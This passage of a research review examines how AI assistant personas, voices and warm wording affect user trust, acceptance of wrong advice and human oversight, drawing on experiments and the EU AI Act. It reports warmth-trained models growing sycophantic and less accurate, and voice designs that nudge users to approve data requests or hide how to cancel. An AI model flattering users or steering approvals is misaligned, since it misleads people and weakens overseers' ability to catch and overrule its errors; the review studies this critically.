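In Zhang's study, an uncertain voice with frequent pauses did not make people more wary of false health information. Their trust in it was 4.52 with the neutral voice, 4.67 with the uncertain one and 4.57 with an exaggerated version. Some participants said that awkward pauses made a speaker sound unconfident or even deceptive, but this barely showed in the ratings. The manipulation may have been too weak, since pauses took up 38% of the uncertain recordings and 36% of the neutral ones.

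*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, who had people answer medical questions with help from an AI and varied how it expressed uncertainty. Participants could consult other sources, and those who searched the web agreed blindly with the AI less often and got more answers right. Expressions of doubt may help, but overall accuracy was still lower than among people who had no AI.

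*New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025), a conceptual paper about the false statements that AI models generate, proposes that their authoritative tone may lead people to trust them or think less carefully. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

Hedging every answer also leads users to reject more good advice. Suppose an assistant gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 80. Without hedges, its user accepts 90% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong. With a hedge on every answer, the user accepts 80% of the right advice and 25% of the wrong. The hedges prevent three accepted errors but cause eight needless rejections, so they are worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as rejecting good advice. That may well be true for medical questions but probably isn't for train times. A user who constantly hears "I could be wrong" will also soon stop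 noticing it.

### Friendly wording

The two best tests of friendliness both used written conversations, and neither changed a voice.

*Chat but Verify*, a study by Liao and Sundar, found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational. The study randomly assigned 477 people to a chatbot with many or few conversational cues. Participants thought they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared list and got an answer containing false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

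Liao and Sundar explain the extra trust with the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A chatty style seems to stop people from making that assumption. This explanation resembles the view that human qualities trigger social habits, though here wording alone was enough to trigger them.

The researchers also tested ways to get people to check the information. Some participants saw a small icon warning that it might be wrong, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could choose whether to click one, and the rest had neither an icon nor a button. According to McVerry, the icon alone wasn't enough, and trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

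People who choose to click may already be suspicious, so the button may not fully explain their lower trust. Comparing people who had to click with people who had no button is fairer, because they were randomly assigned to those groups. Lower trust is also unsurprising after people check whether any evidence supports an answer. The icon's failure is a more useful finding, because the icon resembles the small print that many chatbots display. A spoken assistant has no button, but it could ask "Shall I check that?" and wait for a reply.

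Every answer in that experiment was false, so it can't show whether a conversational style would also have made people believe true answers more. Yazan and colleagues tested both true and false answers. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a genus rather than a single animal.

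Half the participants saw neutral answers. The others saw the same answers rewritten with emotional words and emojis, opening with "Amazing question!" and closing with an offer to explore the topic further. Everyone had a web search button and could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

In the study's statistical model, people had roughly twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer when the chatbot was warm rather than neutral (p = 0.030). Someone who would accept 40% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about 58% of the warm one's, with a plausible range of 42% to 72%.

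Warmth raised the odds of agreeing with right answers by almost as much, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). With an effect of that size, someone who would accept 90% of right answers from the neutral chatbot would accept about 95% from the warm one. These figures are very close to those for the invented persuasive voice in the first section. Warmth seems to have made people more likely to agree with any answer, right or wrong, without making them noticeably worse at telling the two apart.

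Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers because only that one was statistically significant, but the two estimates are too close to suggest that warmth works differently on right and wrong answers. Across all answers, the effect of warmth on agreement was not significant (p = 0.077), so the study needs repeating with more people.

Warmth also had no significant effect on how many questions people got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could easily have picked another wrong one. Warmth may therefore have partly shifted people from other wrong answers to the chatbot's.

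Warmth also didn't significantly change how often people checked the answers, which depended far more on the person. Eighty-two participants opened websites other than AI tools on all six questions, while 63 never did. People who generally trusted chatbots checked less. A friendly manner may therefore do the most harm to people who weren't going to check anyway, because they won't see anything that corrects a wrong answer.

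### A friendly voice may work differently

Results for friendly wording may not carry over to friendly voices. In Zhang's study, a friendly voice lowered trust in false environmental and health information by about half a point. One participant said it "felt too casual for the context", and another compared overly friendly voices to a sales pitch. In the shopping tasks, where friendliness is more normal, the friendly voice raised participants' intention to buy from 2.88 to 3.23.

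Zhong and Ma's older participants preferred friendliness even for health advice. Half of them talked to assistants that added small talk, encouragement and remarks such as "They are delicious together" about fish and tofu. This group rated their trust in the assistants' ability at 4.20, compared with 3.83 among people who heard only the facts. But both groups heard the same synthetic voice, and only the wording was friendlier.

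People may like friendly words but be suspicious of a friendly tone when the subject is serious, which would explain all of these results. Age is another possible explanation, since Zhang's participants were in their twenties and Zhong and Ma's were mostly in their seventies. Younger people have probably heard more cheerful voices trying to sell them something online. No single experiment has varied both the tone and the words, so either explanation could be right.

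### Warm models make more mistakes

Making an assistant friendlier can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to give warmer responses and found that their error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the original models. The increase was larger when users expressed vulnerability.

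The university's announcement, by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), adds that the warm models were 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. It also describes them as up to 30% less accurate, which differs slightly from a drop of 30 percentage points. A model that falls from 80% to 50% correct has lost 30 points but is 37.5% less accurate.

The researchers tried to change only the style. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for making answers warmer. The answers had to be empathetic, reassuring and informal, as if talking to a trusted friend, while keeping every factual detail and using no emojis. The trained models still made more factual errors on new questions.

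A plausible reason is that kindness and agreement tend to go together in human writing. People comforting a friend seldom correct factual errors, so a model that learns to write like them may learn to leave mistakes uncorrected. In Ibrahim and colleagues' summary, most models dismiss the claim that coughing prevents heart attacks as a hoax, but a warmer one might describe coughing as "an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

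The two effects of warmth would compound for a user. Suppose a neutral assistant is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and its user accepts 40% of those wrong answers.

| | Wrong answers | Share accepted | Errors accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral assistant | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Warm wording, same accuracy | 20 | 58% | 12 |
| Less accurate after warmth training, neutral wording | 30 | 40% | 12 |
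| Warm wording and less accurate | 30 | 58% | 17 |

The table combines Yazan's estimate with the smallest rise in errors that Ibrahim and colleagues report, and real assistants may not match either. But it shows why an experiment with prepared answers, like Yazan's, could understate the harm. Such an experiment holds accuracy constant, while training a model to be warm may make it less accurate.

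It also gives developers a reason to add friendliness through the voice, since recording the same answers in a kinder tone doesn't change the words. Training the model that writes the answers to be friendlier is riskier because it could make them less accurate. Developers who do this should retest the model's accuracy afterwards, including on questions from users who sound upset.

### Testing voice, wording and role together

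The evidence that voice or tone leads people to accept wrong information is strongest for friendly wording. Two experiments with a total of 676 people found this effect, one by asking what people believed and the other by recording which answers they chose. An authoritative voice had a much larger effect, but the study was much smaller and may have measured how much an option stood out. The evidence is weakest for confident delivery, because very little of the research on it recorded whether listeners accepted mistakes.

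A larger experiment could test several of these features at once. Researchers would prepare right and wrong answers to the same kinds of question, then vary the delivery (authoritative or neutral), the wording (warm or plain) and the assistant's name (with or without "Doctor"), for eight versions in all. Each participant would hear only one version, so they couldn't compare Doctor Li with Xiao Li, and would hear one answer at a time, so no option could stand out.

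Every participant contributes to all three comparisons, so testing eight versions doesn't require eight times as many people. The roughly 780 judgements of wrong advice needed to test an urgent tone would be enough to detect an effect of the same size from any one feature. Testing whether two features strengthen each other would take more judgements. For example, it would take about 3,100 to detect that an authoritative voice raised acceptance by ten points more when the assistant was called Doctor than when it wasn't.

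Whether people accept right advice matters as much as whether they accept wrong advice, because a voice that raises acceptance of both may help when the assistant is reliable and do harm when it isn't (as in the first section's example).

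## Does persona design undermine human oversight?

If warm wording makes people accept more of a chatbot's answers, both right and wrong, the average user may lose little as long as the chatbot is usually right. The effect matters more for people whose job is to catch mistakes, such as a nurse who approves AI advice before it reaches patients. Ordinary users do the same job when they approve or reject an assistant's request to send an email or make a payment. If the assistant's persona makes them more likely to say yes, their approval is a less reliable check on its mistakes.

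Overseeing an AI system involves noticing that something may be wrong, judging whether it is, and overruling the system if so. A persona could help with one of these and hinder another.

### Noticing, judging and overruling

A voice can alert people to a problem even when they are looking elsewhere. But a persona can hide a problem by changing what the assistant mentions. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* describes tests of 17 characters built on the same language model. All of them answered the factual questions correctly, but when the researchers asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only a character written as an advanced physics student volunteered that computer arithmetic can give a slightly different answer.

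The researchers also asked two characters what to do about a coworker who takes credit for other people's work. A sceptical character and an earnest one both recommended a calm, direct conversation, but only the sceptical one suggested documenting the evidence before going to a manager. Someone who talks only to the earnest character won't know that a step is missing. These tests compared the characters' advice but had no human participants, so they don't show how people would act on it.

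Listeners find it harder to judge advice when they can't look back at the details, and a friendly manner may also make a doubtful answer seem more certain. A persona that sounded unsure when its answers were doubtful could help listeners judge them.

Someone who has decided that the AI is wrong still has to stop it. Contradicting a lifelike voice may feel awkward, although the evidence for this is thin. A company can also make stopping the AI harder. Owens et al. (2022) found that a new user could join Amazon Prime by talking to an Echo Dot speaker but had to go to a website to cancel. They also imagined an assistant that lists the benefits of membership at normal volume, then lowers its volume to explain how to cancel. The 93 people they surveyed found the deceptive designs more problematic than the honest ones, but many saw nothing wrong with the deceptive ones.

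A rough formula shows how the steps combine:

share of errors stopped = N × J × O

To stop an error, a person must notice a possible problem, recognise it as a mistake and overrule the system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they have a 60% chance of noticing a problem, a 70% chance of recognising the mistake once they have noticed it, and an 80% chance of overruling the system once they have recognised it. They then stop about 34 errors in 100. If a charming persona lowers each chance by a tenth, to 54%, 63% and 72%, they stop about 24. But if a voice raises the chance of noticing to 80% while lowering the other two to 60% and 75%, they stop 36. A voice can therefore make people worse at recognising mistakes and overruling the system and still improve oversight, as long as they were missing many problems without it.

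### Asking permission aloud

No persona experiment has yet measured all three steps in this way, but two studies tested situations similar to an agent asking for approval. In *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation* (Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2025), imaginary apps requested personal data. The researchers preregistered both studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data.

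In the first study, 343 people in the UK either read or heard one request from a ride-hailing, fitness or recipe app. In the mildest version of the ride-hailing request, the app asked for a pick-up address and first name and promised to delete them afterwards. In the middle version, it asked for a phone number, which the company would share with other European firms and keep for six months. In the most intrusive version, it asked for credit card details, which the company would share worldwide and keep for ten years. Participants rated how likely they were to accept, from 0 to 100.

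Listeners were less likely than readers to accept the requests, but after correction for multiple comparisons the difference was significant only for the middle request. The published statistics imply that a randomly chosen reader would rate that request higher than a randomly chosen listener about 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Listeners did not find the requests significantly less clear or more intrusive than readers did. Some listeners wanted a written version or a link, and one said that the AI voice "did not fill me with confidence at all".

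So a voice doesn't automatically make people more willing to approve things. That is mildly reassuring, but the requests had no correct answer, so the study can't show whether listeners refused the right ones. A user who rejects an agent's good and bad proposals alike is safer but gets much less out of the agent.

The second study varied how fast the assistant spoke the two options. In it, 594 people heard a request from the fitness app that ended "Please choose Decline or Accept", then clicked a button. Some heard both words at their normal pace, while others heard one of them 20% faster. Leschanowsky and colleagues expected the slower word to stand out and be chosen more often.

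| Share who accepted | Normal pace | Faster "Decline" | Faster "Accept" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least intrusive request | 87% | 89% | 94% |
| Middle request | 40% | 44% | 56% |
| Most intrusive request | 25% | 32% | 23% |

The prediction failed. In five of the six comparisons, people accepted more often when either word was faster, but the differences were not significant at any single level of intrusiveness. When the researchers combined the two altered versions, the odds of acceptance were about 1.5 times as high as with the normal pace (p = 0.047). That increase would raise acceptance from 40% to 50%, for example.

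This evidence is weak because the researchers decided to combine the two groups only after seeing that both leaned the same way, and the result barely reached significance. They suggest that an evenly spoken choice makes people stop and think, while an uneven one lets them accept out of habit. That may be right, but they did not test it, and they advise caution themselves.

Experts in the study set out to build a deceptive prompt but got the direction of its effect wrong. Participants didn't seem to notice the effect. Those who heard an altered prompt rated pace as no more important to their decision than the others did, and were no less satisfied afterwards. An agent's developer could therefore create such an effect by accident and never receive a complaint. The way to detect it is to compare approval rates across versions.

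Acceptance depended far more on what the app asked for than on how it asked. At the normal pace, acceptance fell from 87% to 25% as the request became more intrusive, so most people were paying attention to the content. But they heard a single hypothetical request, could replay it freely and had no data at stake, whereas an agent may ask dozens of times a day. Leschanowsky and colleagues warn that people may stop listening carefully once spoken requests become familiar, in which case the caution seen in the first study would fade.

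### Agreeing more without judging better

An experiment that did not involve voice shows that a design meant to improve oversight can fail to work as intended. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw photographs, specifications and an AI model's written verdict, which was right 75% of the time. Half also saw two more verdicts, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. These were meant to make people more careful when the two disagreed.

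Participants overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, so they could tell the two apart a little. They still overrode correct advice more often overall (in 20.8% of all trials, compared with 9.7% for wrong advice) because correct advice was three times as common.

The separate verdicts didn't make them any better at it. The signal detection measures from the first section, which here come from group averages and so are approximate, hardly differ in sensitivity:

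| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 58.1% | 64.2% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Criterion, c | −0.36 | −0.51 |

People agreed with the AI more. The increase came from cases where the two separate verdicts matched. In those cases, acceptance of wrong advice rose from 62.5% to 75%, even though the AI was no more accurate when the verdicts matched than when they conflicted. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference.

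Both verdicts came from the same AI model, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than two independent opinions. A company that offers several personas could create the same false reassurance. Someone who asks a cheerful assistant and then a stern one may feel that they have had a second opinion, when both run on the same model and share its mistakes. The sceptical and earnest characters in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* gave nearly the same core advice, although they sounded very different.

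### Is it bad to agree more?

Critics of persona design can point to a conflict of interest. A company has a reason to give its assistant a charming voice, because it wants people to enjoy the assistant and keep using it, but those same people are supposed to check the assistant. A company that makes cockpit alarms has no comparable reason to make pilots fond of them.

A persona that increases deference does more harm when more people use it. If 100 million people each get one piece of wrong advice a week, a persona that raises acceptance by one percentage point leads people to accept a million more pieces of wrong advice a week. An experiment with a few hundred people would almost certainly miss a rise that small.

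A counterargument is that people also do harm by overruling AI. Mishra's participants were right about 62% to 67% of the time, depending on what they saw. Accepting every AI verdict would have made them right 75% of the time. A persona that got them to agree more often would therefore have improved their decisions, and a dull one that they ignored would have made them worse. Paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers similarly got worse results. A voice can also reach an overseer who is too busy to look at a screen, and careful judgement can't make up for a message the overseer misses.

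Which side is right depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In Mishra's experiment, people rejected about 2.1 pieces of correct advice for every incorrect piece they caught. That is worthwhile if accepting bad advice is, say, ten times as harmful as rejecting good advice, but not if the two are equally harmful, as they may be for someone shopping for a used car. For example, sending a confidential file to the wrong person can't be undone, while checking the address first takes a few seconds.

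A persuasive persona is therefore most worrying when mistakes are rare, expensive and hard to reverse, because that is when oversight matters most. An assistant has little reason to sound solemn when it suggests a recipe. The case for charm is much weaker when it asks permission to move money, because the request is meant to give the user a chance to refuse.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some used in employment, education and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot unexpected behaviour, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

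Article 14 also names automation bias. Overseers must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the system's output. A company might try to meet this modest requirement with a warning in the training materials, even if its persona made over-reliance worse. Such a warning may not achieve much. In Liao and Sundar's chatbot experiment, an icon indicating that the information might be wrong did not reduce trust by itself.

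Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should regulate over-reliance directly instead of asking for awareness. They also argue that the Act's division of responsibility between providers and the organisations that use their systems doesn't match the causes of automation bias. For example, a provider may choose the voice, while a hospital decides how many other tasks the nurse must handle at once.

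Article 14 doesn't mention voices or personas, but a regulator could argue from its general wording that people can't "effectively" oversee a system whose voice measurably discourages them from overriding it.

Article 14 is also not yet in force for any system. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to assess compliance.

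Even then, Article 14 probably won't help the person with the stomach ache. A general-purpose assistant isn't usually sold as a medical device or triage system, and the article covers people an organisation has assigned to oversee a system, not people who ask it for advice. A system can also count as high-risk if it performs a "safety function", but the July law clarifies that AI intended solely for purposes such as user assistance or convenience doesn't perform one. A chatty assistant in a car would probably fall outside the rules for that reason, while a system that tells the driver to take over might not.

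Article 5, on prohibited practices, has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2026. As quoted in INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*, it bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that a practice is illegal only if it meets all the conditions.

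The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* call for a narrow reading of the bans because the penalties are severe, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They also call for chatbot providers to take proportionate steps against harmful manipulation, including safe design and user control.

A voice could be a manipulative technique under this article. A company that tested dozens of voices to find the one that sold the most fake cancer cures would be taking a large legal risk. A company that picked a warm voice because its customers liked it would probably be safe, even if some of them believed more wrong answers as a result. Speaking the word "Accept" faster in a request for data is harder to classify. It might change people's decisions, and a company might do it deliberately, but regulators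 would have to show that the extra data sharing was likely to do significant harm.

Two other duties are already in force, but neither does much about tone. Since August, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The participants in Busby's phone experiment knew they were dealing with an AI, and the calls still changed their views. Companies must also support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the July law softened this duty, they had to ensure that understanding.

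Leschanowsky and colleagues point out that European rules on deceptive design mostly cover screens, or deception in general, and largely leave out voice. The rules prohibit manipulating people, but a developer can't tell from them whether a voice assistant may say one option more quietly than another.

### What developers publish about their voices

*How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) is an unusually detailed account from OpenAI. The company worked with casting directors, who received more than 400 submissions from actors. Among other qualities, it wanted voices that were warm and approachable and that inspired trust. Any company would want this for its product, but for oversight, trust should rise and fall with the system's accuracy, and a voice that inspires trust does so even when the answer is wrong.

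OpenAI also tested whether a voice model could change political opinions, in an experiment with more than 3,800 people in the United States (*GPT-4o System Card*, 2024). AI audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips did, and spoken conversations with the AI shifted them 65% as much as conversations with humans. A week later, the effects had almost disappeared.

This was a serious test, but it compared AI with people rather than one voice with another. It also measured opinions on questions with no agreed answer, so it couldn't show whether any voice led people to accept more mistakes. The model it tested is now more than two years old.

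Customers have little basis for comparing personas across companies. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* reports that developers describe personality in incompatible ways: Anthropic has published statements of values and an account of how it trains its model's character, OpenAI offers preset styles, and some companion apps use sliders or written backstories. OpenAI has also acknowledged that it is hard to predict how changes in personality will affect users over time.

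Testing the standard voices would cover only part of the problem, because businesses that build on OpenAI's voice model can give it a persona OpenAI has never tested.

### Making people decide first

Of the remedies designers have proposed, requiring people to make their own decision before they see the AI's has the best experimental support. Mishra and colleagues cite research on "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs on written advice, including this one. The designs reduced over-reliance, but they took more effort, and people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best.

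Deciding on an answer before getting advice doesn't fully protect people from the influence of a voice. Everyone in Schreuter's quiz answered each question before getting a hint, and people who heard the hints in a human voice changed more answers than people who read them. Deciding first also works only for people who can form an opinion. A nurse can write down a likely diagnosis before hearing the AI's, but a patient may not know enough to suggest one.

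With an agent, the user could instead set limits in advance. Someone who tells an assistant to spend no more than £150 on a hotel can check its proposal against that limit, however appealing it makes a £210 room sound.

### Keeping a written record

A screen could show what the assistant said so that listeners wouldn't have to remember it, and some listeners in the permission study asked for this. But adding text may not remove the voice's influence. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, everyone could read the answers, but those who also heard them rated them as more accurate.

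A record is probably more useful for approving actions than for judging advice. Before a payment, the screen could show the amount and recipient, taken from the payment system rather than from the assistant's description. The user could then catch a digit that the voice garbled or a detail that it left out. This protection is worth having even if the voice has no persuasive effect. Some users will approve the payment without looking, so it is unclear how many mistakes they would catch this way.

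### Sounding unsure

In 2022, Dubiel and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that an assistant could hesitate or stretch its syllables when it isn't certain. In their example, a user asks whether there are any cheaper flights, and the assistant says "em" before answering that there may be.

Later evidence isn't encouraging. In Zhang and colleagues' study, an uncertain voice did not lower trust in false health information, though its pauses may have been too subtle. In Schreuter's quiz, the human recordings changed the most answers, and they sometimes included an "oh" or an "uhm". The experiment didn't isolate the effect of these hesitations, but they may make a voice more persuasive by making it sound more human.

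Words are likely to work better. "I'm not sure about the dose" tells the listener what to check, whereas "um" could mean anything.

### Using a plainer voice for approvals

An assistant could keep its usual personality for conversation and switch to a neutral voice when it asks to do something important. Dubiel and colleagues similarly recommend letting users choose an openly synthetic voice. Zhang's comparison of neutral and authoritative voices supports the idea only indirectly, since the authoritative voice's advantage may have come partly from standing out.

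The switch itself might help by signalling that the next question matters. Leschanowsky and colleagues suggest signalling this with a short alert sound before a request for permission. They also propose adding friction, for example by having the assistant repeat what the user is agreeing to and ask again, or by requiring a full sentence instead of "yes". They caution that this could frustrate people. If an agent asked for 50 approvals a day and each confirmation took ten seconds, its user would spend more than eight minutes a day on them, and would soon be confirming without thinking. It makes sense to save the friction for actions that are hard to undo.

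The evidence is weak that decisions shift when the options in a prompt are spoken at different paces or volumes. Still, an honest company has no good reason to use such a prompt, since speaking both options the same way has no downside.

### Testing personas on wrong advice

Developers could also test each persona before release. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* proposes putting an assistant under social pressure, for instance by having a user flatter it or reject a correct answer, and comparing its replies with those it gives in a calm version of the same conversation. The tests would score style separately from substance. Developers would repeat them after every update, which is affordable because the tests need no human participants.

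Such tests could catch a persona that gives in to users' mistakes, a known risk of training models to be warm. To learn how people respond to the voice, which these tests can't show, developers would have to play listeners right and wrong advice in the old and new voices and count how much of each kind they accept.

A company testing whether a new voice makes people accept more wrong advice would need more listeners than most academic studies have. If people accept 40% of wrong advice and the new voice makes no difference, the company would need about 1,200 judgements of wrong advice per voice for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise in acceptance of more than five percentage points. That is a lot for a university laboratory, but a company with millions of users could easily collect that many. It could decide in advance how large a rise it would tolerate, and set a stricter limit for a voice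 used to request payment approvals than for one used to read out recipes.
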